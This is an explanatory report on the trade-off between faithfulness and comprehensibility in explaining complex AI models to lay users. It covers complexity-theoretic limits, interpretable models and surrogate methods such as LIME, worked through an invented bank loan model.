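# Fidelity and comprehensibility in explaining complex models to lay users

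## Models, explanations and readers who are not experts

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to explain why a model gave a particular output. Such work predates the term; MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, had a component for explaining its advice, and in the 1980s the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski proposed that people should be able to interpret the results of machine learning in natural language, as Martens, Shmueli and colleagues recount in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025). Models have since become far larger, and organisations use them in decisions about credit, bail and medical treatment. Most of the people affected do not know how such models work, so they need explanations short and plain enough to follow. Any such explanation of a large model has to be simpler than the model itself. A simpler explanation can go wrong by omission, leaving out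 part of what the model does, or by distortion, saying something false about it.

### A model small enough to check

Here, a model is a rule for turning inputs into an output. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) writes it as a function, ŷ = f(x), where x is a list of facts about a case, such as a person's income and debts, and ŷ is the model's prediction or decision.

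Take an invented bank whose loan model has four yes/no inputs: whether the applicant's debt is low, whether their income is high, whether they are already a customer, and whether they live in one of the postcode areas on a list that the bank keeps. The rule is:

> Approve if debt is low AND (income is high OR (the applicant is an existing customer AND lives outside the listed areas)).

Four yes/no inputs allow 2⁴ = 16 possible applicants. The model rejects the eight with high debt. Of the eight with low debt, it approves all four who have a high income. Of the other four, it approves only the existing customer outside the listed areas. The model therefore approves 5 of the 16.

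Suppose Dana applies. Her debt is low, her income is not high, she has been a customer for years, and she lives in a listed area. The model rejects her application. Working out why takes a few seconds, and anyone can check the explanation the bank sends her against the rule, which people can't do with real models.

A real bank would also use the model as part of a larger system. Martens and colleagues distinguish an AI model from an AI system, which may combine several models and add business rules, guard rails and blacklists. An applicant refused because her name is on a blacklist could receive a perfectly accurate explanation of the model and still not learn why the bank turned her down.

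### Why nobody can follow a large model step by step

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), by Zachary Lipton, offers a strict test of whether a person can fully understand a model. The person must be able to take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. The loan model passes easily. For other models, the answer depends on whether the person must follow the whole model or only a single decision. A decision tree, which is a branching series of questions, can have thousands of branches and still need only a dozen questions for any one applicant, so a person could trace one decision without being able to take in the whole tree. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, ties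 the limit on what a reader can follow to the mental effort of tracing a decision path.

A current language model does far more arithmetic than a person could work through by hand, wherever the line is drawn. Mistral (2026) reports that Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token. That makes about 104 billion operations per token, not counting some additional ones. A person doing one operation per second without sleeping would need roughly 3,300 years to calculate a single token.

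Readers cannot simply look up what the steps in a language model's computation mean. Engineers write an ordinary program line by line, but a language model acquires procedures that nobody wrote by training on large amounts of data. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) that these procedures are inscrutable even to the developers. Its researchers built a method for tracing them, but even on short, simple prompts it captured only a fraction of the computation. A person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

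A model is a black box when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. The two causes call for different remedies. Publishing the loan model would be enough to let people follow it, but a model with a trillion parameters would still be too complex to follow after it was published.

### Who the lay users are

A lay user is someone without technical training in complex models who acts on a model's output or is affected by it. Dana is a lay user, as are the loan officer who has to tell her the result and a judge who reads a model's estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Lay users can be of any intelligence or rank. A minister who approves a policy on a system's advice may know the policy field very well and still be a lay user of the system, and the minister's decision affects far more people than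 one loan does.

These readers want different things from an explanation. Martens and colleagues describe managers who must justify outputs to customers, regulators who want evidence of compliance, and affected people for whom a simplified account may or may not be enough. They also distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The first question is about how the model reached its decision, while the second is about Dana's finances, which the model may not explain. It based its decision on her address, which may or may not track the risk of default. A lay reader who asks the first question can easily mistake the answer for an answer to the second.

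Which errors matter also depends on what the explanation is for. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist looking for discoveries in a model of protein interactions. The applicant wants a short list of things to change and needs every item on it to work. The scientist can weed out false leads and would rather have some than miss a discovery. The applicant has no way to do this, so if the bank tells her to change something that the model ignores, she may spend a year on it for nothing.

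### Four words for the quality of an explanation

Fidelity is how often an explanation, used as a predictor, gives the same output as the model over a stated set of inputs. Suppose the bank explains its policy as "we lend to people with low debt and a high income". This matches the model for 15 of the 16 possible applicants, a fidelity of about 94%. The exception is the existing customer outside the listed areas who has low debt but not a high income. Fidelity depends on the set of inputs, and among the four applicants with low debt and no high income, the same explanation is right for three, or 75%.

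Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the model's output. It can differ from fidelity, although the literature often treats the two as one. Subhash and colleagues use the words interchangeably. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) do the same in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for language-processing models, and add that the field has no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. Suppose the bank's computer never applies the rule and instead looks each applicant up in a stored list of the five approved profiles. The rule would still match the computer's decisions on all 16 applicants, so its fidelity would be perfect, but it would be a wrong account of how the computer reached them.

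Researchers disagree about how much one can infer from matching outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that many tests of faithfulness assume, without stating it, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They report this assumption without endorsing it. Lyu and colleagues reject it and offer a strong counterexample, which is that many sorting procedures return the same sorted list by quite different steps. A mismatch in outputs does show that an explanation is wrong somewhere, but a match is weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful.

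The remaining two terms concern the reader. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Comprehensibility is how well the intended reader can understand and use the explanation. Lyu and colleagues treat both as plausibility, but it helps to separate them. Dana could easily understand an explanation that her loan was denied because of her address, and still not believe it. Subhash and colleagues define an explanation's complexity as the mental effort needed to understand it, though in practice the formulas mostly measure its size. Size is a rough guide to that effort, since an applicant may not understand even a small chart of numerical weights that a data scientist reads easily.

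### Why asking people cannot measure faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that showing people an explanation and asking whether it is good cannot establish its faithfulness. To judge whether an explanation accurately reports a model's reasoning, a person would have to know that reasoning already, and would then not need the explanation. People can only compare the explanation with how they would have decided themselves, or with how they suppose a sensible machine would decide, which measures plausibility.

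The same objection applies to a subtler method, in which researchers collect the reasons people give for the right answer and score explanations by how well they match those reasons. A faithful explanation has to report how the model reached its answer even when the model is wrong, or right for strange reasons, but this method rewards explanations that make the model's reasoning look human.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model, so measuring their decisions instead of asking their opinions doesn't establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented case. A system highlights words in a text and presents them as the words that mattered to the model. When the model's answer is correct, the system highlights random meaningful words; when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to trust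 the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust those with highlighted commas, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model worked. The case is contrived, since a designer would need to know which answers were wrong, but any correlation between how convincing the explanations look and how often the model is right will help users somewhat.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, tested five explanation methods for simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's outputs on related inputs after reading an explanation. Users' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. Simulatability is a more modest quality than faithfulness, and an imperfect measure of it, because an explanation can give the answer away. In the extreme case, as Lyu and colleagues note, the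 "explanation" could simply be the model's output.

It is less clear what should replace human judgement. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, Sun (2026) observes that nobody can check a measure against a model's true reasoning, and that the existing measures seem to capture different things. Such a check is possible for the loan model only because its rule is written out.

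### Four explanations of a refusal

An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. The bank has refused Dana and Omar, and Omar's debt is high.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | To Omar: "Your debt is too high. We lend to nobody with high debt." | To Dana: "Your employment is not stable enough." |
| Implausible | To Dana: "You live in a listed postcode area. With an address outside those areas, you would have got the loan." | To Dana: "You applied on a Tuesday." |

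Omar's explanation is excellent. It is short, he will believe it, and it omits nothing relevant to his case, because when debt is high no other input can give him a better outcome.

The employment explanation adapts an example from Martens and colleagues. It is false, because the model has no input for employment, but banks do care about employment and Dana has no reason to doubt it. The postcode explanation is true, although it leaves out income, which would also have changed the result. She may well find it absurd that an address should outweigh years as a customer. As Lyu and colleagues say, an explanation can look wrong either because it is unfaithful or because it is faithful and the model works in an odd way. Dana can't tell which is the case here. If the bank asked her which explanation was more convincing and used that one, it would send her the false one.

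Of the two unfaithful explanations, the Tuesday one does less harm, because nobody would act on it. That is why Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who uses a model's prediction of reoffending. The judge would believe that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning and would give it legal weight.

### The trade-off, and a different one with a similar name

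An explanation can be both comprehensible and faithful, as Omar's is, but this becomes difficult when the model is large. Daniel Weld and Gagan Bansal describe this "Comprehensibility / Fidelity Trade-Off" in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018). A good explanation is easy to understand and faithful, they write, but the two requirements "almost always conflict". Their example is a neural network (a model built from layers of simple connected units, or nodes) with millions of nodes. A complete and accurate trace of one prediction would be far too complex to understand, and they write that any simplification sacrifices faithfulness.

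Weld and Bansal use "fidelity" in their heading and "faithfulness" in their argument. In the terms used above, their claim is mainly about faithfulness, because simplification damages the record of how the output came about. Their example doesn't fully support the claim. A full trace is almost certainly unreadable, but whether every shorter account must be less faithful depends on whether omissions count against an explanation as much as errors do, and that needs its own argument. They respond to the problem by proposing interactive explanations, which let a user start with a simple account and ask for more detail until satisfied.

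The trade-off between fidelity and comprehensibility is often confused with the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which is about which model to build. Accuracy is how well a model predicts real outcomes, such as who repays a loan, while fidelity is how well an explanation matches the model. An explanation can be faithful or misleading whether the model is right about every borrower or wrong about every one. If the bank adopts the four-input rule as its actual model, the rule is its own explanation, so no fidelity is lost. Whether the bank would then make worse loans than a competitor with a neural network is disputed.

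The evidence on whether interpretability reduces accuracy is mixed. Weld and Bansal cite work by Rich Caruana and colleagues on models that add up the separate effects of single features and pairs of features. A person can inspect each effect on a chart. With a moderate number of meaningful features, these models performed about as well as neural networks. One of them, for predicting death from pneumonia, had learned that asthma lowers the risk, probably because asthma patients get prompt and aggressive treatment. Doctors could see the error on the chart and correct it. For text, images and sound, where the features run into the millions, Weld and Bansal judged in 2018 that interpretable models did not perform nearly as well. Lyu and colleagues found some studies of language models in which explainability reduced accuracy and others in which explanations improved it.

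Choosing an interpretable model doesn't remove the trade-off between fidelity and comprehensibility. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that must be verified. Comprehensibility also depends on the model's size. In the models that Caruana's group studied, the number of charts can grow with the square of the number of features, because each pair of features can have its own chart. A hundred features make 4,950 pairs, and a doctor who wanted to understand the whole model would need a summary of it.

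## Why a simpler explanation must leave something out or get something wrong

Weld and Bansal supported their trade-off with a single example, the unreadable trace of a large neural network. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gave an argument meant to cover every black-box model. She writes that explanations of such models "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched its model completely would equal the model and could replace it. If people could also understand that explanation, the model would not have been a black box.

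An explanation can equal a model in every output and still be simpler than the model as stored. Suppose the bank's computer stores a table listing all 16 possible applicants, with a decision beside each. The one-line lending rule is shorter than the table and always agrees with it. This doesn't refute Rudin's argument, because she counts a model with such a short equivalent as interpretable. But it shows that an explanation is bound to differ from the model only if it is simpler than the shortest possible description of what the model does, and that description may be short even when the model is large.

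### The complexity gap theorem

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) turns this into a theorem using Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f correctly on every input. A long table with a strong pattern has low complexity because a short program can generate it, while a table with no pattern has complexity about equal to its own length. Changing the programming language changes K(f) by no more than a fixed amount, since a program can begin with a translator. No general procedure can calculate K(f), so the measure is useful for proofs but poorly suited to measuring actual models.

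The theorem concerns a model f and an explanation g that also gives an output for every input:

> If K(g) < K(f), then there is at least one input x for which g(x) ≠ f(x).

The proof takes three steps. Suppose g gave the same output as f on every input. Then f and g would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. So K(f) could be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption. (Rao's version asks that g be simpler by some constant margin, but the proof doesn't need the margin if one language measures both.)

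The theorem is correct, but it guarantees only one mismatch. A model with thirty yes/no inputs has more than a billion possible cases, and an explanation that failed on exactly one of them would satisfy the theorem. Rao nevertheless derives a "regulatory impossibility" result from it, according to which no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. The proof measures error by the single worst input, so for a yes/no model, one mismatch in a billion counts as the largest error possible. A regulator who cares how often explanations fail, as most would, therefore learns nothing from the result.

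Program length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Rao equates it with the mental resources a person needs to understand the function. A program too long to read is certainly hard to understand, but so are some short ones. A few lines of code can generate the digits of pi, yet nobody can tell what the millionth digit is by reading them. The theorem doesn't apply to explanations longer than the model's shortest program, and a longer explanation with worked examples may be both easier to follow and exactly right.

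### Silence or error

The theorem applies only to explanations that predict an output for every input, and many explanations don't. Subhash and colleagues distinguish explanations that make their own predictions, such as a set of if-then rules, from lists of the features that mattered most. A list alone can't be used to predict an output. One common workaround keeps the listed features, resets the others to a standard value and runs the original model on the result, so the prediction still comes from the model.

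A simplified explanation can be entirely true if it predicts only some of the model's outputs. The bank told Omar, "We lend to nobody with high debt", which is simpler than the bank's rule and has no exceptions. But it predicts the decision in only eight of the 16 cases. A simplified explanation must either get some outputs wrong or leave some open, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

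The loan model is small enough to work out how much a simpler explanation must get wrong or leave out. For each number of inputs, the middle column below gives the score of the best rule that uses that many inputs and must predict every case. The right-hand column gives the number of applicants whose results the bank can determine with certainty from that many inputs.

| Inputs used | Applicants predicted correctly, out of 16 | Applicants settled with certainty, out of 16 |
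|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 1 (debt) | 13 | 8 |
| 2 (debt and income) | 15 | 12 |
| 3 (debt, income, and either customer status or address) | 15 | 14 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |

Fidelity doesn't necessarily rise steadily as an explanation gets longer. With no inputs, the bank's best explanation is "We reject everybody," which is right for 11. "We approve people with low debt" is right for 13, and adding income makes it right for 15. Adding a third input doesn't improve on that, because customer status and address matter only in combination. Someone who knows that a low-debt, lower-income applicant is a customer, but not where she lives, still has to guess between one approval and one rejection.

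The right-hand column does rise at the third input, because learning that the applicant is not an existing customer definitively settles two more cases, although it corrects no prediction. An explanation that makes no guesses can therefore benefit from detail that doesn't improve the predictions of one that guesses.

If the bank explains its decisions using only debt and income, it must either be wrong about one applicant, a customer it would in fact approve, or leave four applicants, including Dana, without an answer. Telling Dana "It depends on other factors" is true but no use to her. Whether it is worth leaving four people without an answer to avoid a falsehood about one depends on what those people would do with the explanation. Some philosophers defend useful falsehoods outright.

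Changing a single word can turn a false explanation into a true but incomplete one. If a lender makes exceptions, "We lend only to people with low debt and a high income" is false. Replacing "only" with "mostly" makes it true, but leaves out who the exceptions are. Rudin similarly proposes calling many so-called explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", because they show how predictions vary with features, not how the model computes them.

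She is harsher about explanations that claim more. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, she writes, a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, so one can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. That follows only if nobody can tell which explanations are incorrect. A bank that knows where its summary of the model fails can withhold it in those cases, so that the summary leaves them out instead of getting them wrong. Her objection stands when nobody knows where the summary fails, which is often the case.

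Even an explanation that matches every output can be unfaithful, as the case of the stored list of approved profiles showed. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that its own model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. Since COMPAS is secret, she can say only that this is possible. Either way, a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't, so the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could predict the outputs well while being false about how the original model produced them. Rao's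 theorem covers only mismatched outputs, so it doesn't capture this kind of distortion.

### How much error a short explanation has to accept

Knowing how error grows as an explanation shrinks would be more useful than knowing only that at least one mismatch is guaranteed. The exact relationship is known for the hardest kind of model, one whose outputs have no pattern.

A model with n yes/no inputs has N = 2ⁿ possible cases. If a coin flip decides the model's answer to each case, its full description is a list of N bits. For nearly every such list, no program much shorter than N bits can reproduce it, because there are 2^N possible lists and far fewer short programs.

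Now allow the explanation to be wrong on a fraction e of the cases. One explanation is then good enough for every list that differs from it in at most eN places. There are about 2^(N·H(e)) such lists, where

> H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

is the binary entropy, which rises from 0 when e is 0 to 1 when e is one half. Covering all 2^N lists therefore takes at least about 2^N ÷ 2^(N·H(e)) different explanations, and singling out one from that many takes N × (1 − H(e)) bits. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with compression that loses detail, shows that for long lists this number of bits is also enough. The share of the full description that an explanation needs is therefore 1 − H(e).

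| Share of cases the explanation gets wrong | Share of the full description it needs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 25% | 19% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 0% | 100% |

A coin-flip explanation requires no description of the model and is right half the time. Being right three-quarters of the time takes a fairly short description, and each further improvement requires more additional length. Cutting the error from 10% to 1% takes another 39% of the full description.

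Even an explanation that allows many errors is too long for a person to read once a patternless model has a moderate number of inputs. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, estimate from average reading speeds that a person reading without a break can read about 4 billion bits of English a year. At that rate, the full list of outputs for a patternless model with thirty yes/no inputs would take more than three months to read, and a version that is wrong in a quarter of cases would take about eighteen days.

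A model that learns from past borrowers can predict new ones only because there are regularities to learn, and an explanation can use the same regularities. In the loan model, for example, two of the four inputs are enough to predict 15 of the 16 decisions. If coin flips had determined the decisions, the best rule based on two given inputs would match 11 of them on average. The curve describes the worst case, and nobody knows how far below it a large trained model lies.

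### Which of Rao's stronger results hold up

Rao also claims, in a theorem about random yes/no functions, that any explanation more than roughly n bits short of the full N bits is almost certainly wrong on at least a quarter of the cases. This conflicts with the curve, and a simple counterexample refutes it. An explanation that stores 60% of the answers and answers "no" to everything else is right about the stored 60% and about roughly half of the remaining 40%. It therefore errs on about 20% of the cases, using little more than 60% of the full description.

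The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Rao multiplies the number of possible explanations of up to k bits, which is about 2^k, by the chance that any particular one does well, which is at most about 2^(−0.18N). The product is tiny if k is less than about 0.18N. Rao lets k come close to N and asserts that the product is still tiny, but it is then enormous, so the bound proves nothing. The argument does still show that an explanation with less than about 18% of the full description will almost certainly get at least a quarter of a random function wrong, which agrees with the 19% in the table.

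There is a different problem with Rao's claim that every explanation simpler than the model has an error above zero. For worst-case error, the claim restates the complexity gap theorem. But Rao also asserts it for average error over the inputs people actually submit, where it can fail. Suppose all the bank's existing customers live in the listed areas. The two-input rule fails only for an existing customer outside those areas, so it is right about everyone who applies, even though it is simpler than the model. Rao's proof tries to rule this out by arguing that the simpler rule, plus corrections for the inputs that never occur, would describe the whole model in less than the minimum length. But the corrections can be arbitrarily long, so there is no contradiction.

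This failure helps anyone writing explanations, because an explanation only has to be as complicated as the model's behaviour on cases that come up. Rao makes a similar point later in the paper about data with a thousand measurements per case that in practice vary in only about ten independent ways. For smoothly varying models, the length of a good explanation then depends on the number of independent ways the data vary, not the number of measurements. An explanation can safely ignore cases that never arise, but if it ignores rare ones, the applicants in those cases still get a wrong explanation.

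Rao is partly right about local explanations, which cover only inputs close to one case. A local explanation can always do at least as well as a global one of the same length, since the global one could be reused. But Rao's further claim, that local explanations stay very short even as the neighbourhood grows, doesn't follow. Suppose a model scores applicants out of 100, and the score changes by at most one point for every €100 of income. If the reader tolerates an error of five points, "your score is about 60" is good enough for everyone within €500 of the applicant's income. Rao's proof works for neighbourhoods of this size, where the explanation amounts to saying that the model's output barely changes.

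If the neighbourhood is ten times wider, a single number is no longer enough. The proof splits the wider area into small regions and uses a program that returns the right number for each. Its bit count includes the description of the regions' size but not the storage of the numbers. There are about ten numbers to store with one input, and on the order of ten billion with ten inputs that behave like income. A short explanation may still exist if the model follows a simple formula in that area, but Rao's theorem doesn't guarantee one.

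Rao's lower bound for smooth models fails for constant functions. The bound is supposed to hold for every function whose output changes no faster than a certain rate. A function that always returns the same number meets that condition, and one short sentence explains it perfectly.

### A bound that includes the model's performance

Rao's theorem starts from a complicated model, whatever the reason for its complexity. Suzuki and Wang start from the task, and argue that if a task is complex and a system does it well, no complete explanation of the system can be short. They call this a quadrilemma because four things can't all hold at once: a complex task, good performance, an explanation that people can understand, and complete faithfulness. Nobody has a formula for what people can understand, so they use shortness instead, which they treat as a requirement for any understandable explanation.

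Their inequality, for an input X and a correct output Y, is:

> E[−log Q(Y | X)] + E[L·|e| + 2 log(L·|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y | X)] + c

E stands for the average over the inputs and correct outputs that occur. The terms are as follows.

- Q(Y | X) is the probability that the system gives to the correct output. Its negative logarithm measures how much the correct output surprises the system, in bits. A good system has a low average surprise.
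- |e| is the number of characters in the explanation of how the system behaves on that input, and L is the largest number of bits that one character takes up, which is 7 for plain English text. L·|e| is therefore the explanation's length in bits.
- 2 log(L·|e| + 1) is a small extra charge for marking where the explanation ends.
- C(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output when given the input. This is Kolmogorov complexity again, applied to individual answers.
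- c is a fixed number that is the same for every system and every input. It is negative in the proof, so it loosens the bound a little.

A complete explanation lets a computer calculate the probability of every possible output. Given those probabilities, a standard coding method can encode the correct output in about as many bits as its surprisal, which is higher for less probable outputs. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces the correct output, so their combined length can't be less than the output's complexity, which is the length of the shortest such program. If a correct output has a complexity of 10,000 bits and a surprisal of 2,000 bits, the explanation has to supply roughly the other 8,000 bits, or a little over 1,100 characters.

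How much information the inequality requires the explanation to contain depends on why the outputs are complex. Suppose the correct output is a fresh series of a thousand coin flips, which has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. Nobody can predict coin flips, so even the best possible system has a surprise of 1,000 bits, which accounts for the whole right-hand side. "Every sequence is equally likely" is a complete explanation of that system. Now suppose the correct output is always the same patternless string of a thousand bits, like a password. A system that has memorised it has zero surprise, so the explanation must supply about 1,000 bits, which means it has to contain the password.

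Only complexity beyond plain unpredictability makes it harder for a simple explanation to be faithful, as Suzuki and Wang recognise. Their Proposition 7 uses a single memorised string, as in the password case, to prove that this excess can be arbitrarily large. The proof shows that such tasks exist, but it does not estimate the excess in conversation or medical diagnosis, and Suzuki and Wang accept that there is little hope of calculating the complexity term for any real task.

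The definition of C(Y | X) also limits what the inequality can show. A program can always contain the answer and print it, so an answer's complexity is never much more than its length. A yes/no decision like Dana's carries one bit, far too little to outweigh the constant, so the inequality sets no minimum length for an explanation of it. For a thousand-word reply from a language model, the inequality can never require an explanation of that one reply much longer than a thousand words, which most people could read in a few minutes. To show that a complete explanation of a whole system must be unreadable, one would have to show that a great many answers, taken together, contain a large amount of structure that can't be summarized more briefly. That is plausible for language, but the inequality doesn't establish it.

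Finally, the inequality applies only to completely faithful explanations. Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of any output to any desired precision, which is closer to perfect fidelity as this report uses the term. An explanation that is always off by a tenth of a percentage point fails this test, so the inequality does not apply to it. They list less faithful explanations as future work. They advise explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application, and designing rules for AI on the assumption that every explanation is incomplete.

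That advice is sensible even without the inequality. As they point out, a model's published parameters and code are already a complete explanation of its behaviour, but those of even a small language model, with 7 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, would take about 14 years to read without a break. A much shorter explanation may exist that nobody has found.

### Using a simple model from the start

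Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the quadrilemma disappears when a task is simple enough for a short program to do it well. Rudin wants people who make high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. Her proposal depends on many important tasks being that simple.

Rudin calls it a myth that a simpler model must be less accurate. She limits this claim to data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests, rather than the pixels of a photograph. When such data is properly prepared, she writes, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between neural networks and much simpler methods.

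Rudin's main example is COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. She compares it with a model consisting of three if-then rules about age and past crimes, which an algorithm called CORELS found by searching for patterns in data, and reports that the two predict new arrests equally well. The short model also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

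This is good evidence that the courts gain little accuracy from the complexity of COMPAS. It is weaker evidence that simple models match the best complex ones, since COMPAS may be easy to match. The three rules also don't explain COMPAS, because two models that are each correct for 70% of defendants can disagree about as many as 60% of them. The remedy works for future decisions, but it can't tell defendants whom COMPAS has already scored why they got those scores.

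Rudin's other example comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and records of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from being able to read the models, notice false assumptions about where the data came from, and correct the data before trying again. The most accurate models at the end of this process were small. Simplicity helped accuracy here much as it did when doctors spotted the asthma error in the pneumonia model from Caruana's group.

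Most of this evidence comes from Rudin, an advocate of interpretable models who is reporting on her own projects, and "often no significant difference" still allows for tasks where the difference is large. The example she criticizes from the opposing side is no stronger. DARPA, the American military research agency, published a graph of accuracy falling as interpretability rises, but Rudin points out that it was not based on data. A bank could test for a trade-off in its own lending by fitting an interpretable model and a more complex one to its records and comparing their predictions with who repaid. Rudin suspects that many developers never try, partly because they believe the trade-off is inevitable and partly because a company that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell three rules that anybody can copy.

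Rudin's position is harder to defend for images. She accepts that neural networks brought major gains in computer vision, and argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into them without losing accuracy. But she describes a spectrum of interpretability, from models that people understand in full to models that are only lightly constrained, for example so that the output always rises with a certain input. People who use a lightly constrained model still need an explanation of whatever the constraint doesn't cover.

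For general conversation, translation and writing, there is no simple model to switch to. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that no short program can generate text well enough. They don't claim to have proved this, but they note in support that computers couldn't do it until large language models arrived. Rudin, whose experience was in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, wrote in 2018 that she had yet to meet a high-stakes decision that required a complete black box. A hospital that wants a risk score may well be able to use a simple model, as she advises. But if its doctors want a system that answers questions about a patient's notes in plain English, they will be using a language model, and any explanation they can follow will leave out or misstate some of what it does.

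## Explaining a model with a simpler substitute

When a model is too complex to read, people can build a smaller model, called a surrogate, that imitates it and read that instead. Building a surrogate only requires feeding inputs to the original model and seeing its outputs, so the method also works on models whose inner workings are secret.

To make a surrogate for a whole model, the builder collects a set of inputs, such as past loan applications, and runs each one through the model. The builder then fits a small decision tree or a short rule to the inputs and the model's outputs, and shows it to the user. The surrogate is trained to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying explanations, gives an example of a tree trained on a neural network's predictions. The tree is at most three levels deep, so a reader can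 trace any decision by answering at most three questions.

The inputs can also be artificial. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, generate new inputs while fitting the tree so that it matches the model on more than the original data. They tried this on a model of diabetes risk, and a physician confirmed a causal problem that the tree had revealed. They also write that a tree that approximates a model well "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model", but this claim is too strong, as the example of the stored list of approved profiles showed.

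Suppose the invented bank wants a surrogate for its loan model and considers two rules:

- "We approve people with low debt and high income."
- "We approve people with low debt who either have a high income or are existing customers."

Each rule agrees with the model on 15 of the 16 possible applicants. The income rule fails only for the low-debt, lower-income customer outside the listed areas. The customer rule fails only for Dana, approving her when the model rejects her. Neither rule includes the postcode areas, although Dana would have got the loan at a different address.

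An algorithm that maximizes only fidelity could return either rule. If it returns the customer rule, the bank can't use that rule to explain Dana's refusal, because it predicts that she was approved. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) counts a surrogate's explanation of a case as valid only if the surrogate and the model agree on that case.

### A surrogate for a single decision

Dana doesn't need a rule that fits every applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME fits a simpler model mainly to cases that resemble the one being explained. They point out that a feature can matter a lot overall but not at all in a particular case, or the other way round.

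LIME first describes the case in terms that a reader can understand, such as which words a document contains. It makes many altered copies, for example by deleting words, and records the model's output for each. It then looks for the surrogate that solves

> ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

- x is the case to explain, f is the model, and g is a candidate surrogate from a family G of simple models. Ribeiro and colleagues mostly use linear models, which give each feature a weight and add the weights up.
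- πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) is the importance of an altered case z, where D is its distance from x. It is 1 for an identical case and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The width σ controls how fast it falls.
- L(f, g, πₓ) is the fidelity loss. For each altered case, LIME takes the difference between the model's output and the surrogate's, squares it and multiplies it by πₓ(z). The loss is the sum of the results, so errors on nearby cases cost more.
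- Ω(g) is the complexity penalty, which could be the depth of a tree or the number of features with a non-zero weight.

In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues set a hard limit on the surrogate's length, although the formula appears to trade fidelity against simplicity. The penalty is zero for a surrogate with up to K features and infinite for anything longer. They used K = 10 in their simulations and K = 6 in a test where people chose between two models. They suggest that K could be as large as the user can handle, but whoever runs LIME sets it, not the user. That person also chooses the width σ, the measure of distance and the terms of the description.

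Those choices can decide whether Dana learns what role her address played in the decision. With only 16 possible applicants, the bank can fit the surrogate to all of them instead of sampling. The table shows how much each change to Dana's application moves a linear surrogate's output, where 0 means rejection and 1 means approval.

| Change to Dana's application | All 16 applicants count equally | Importance falls to a quarter with each difference from Dana |
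|---|---|---|
| High debt | −0.63 | −0.33 |
| High income | +0.38 | +0.67 |
| Not an existing customer | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Address outside the listed areas | +0.13 | +0.51 |

If the bank limits each surrogate to two features, the one that weights all applicants equally keeps debt and income, while the one that gives more weight to applicants similar to Dana keeps income and address. Both are correct results of the same method for the same refusal, but only the second shows Dana that her address counted.

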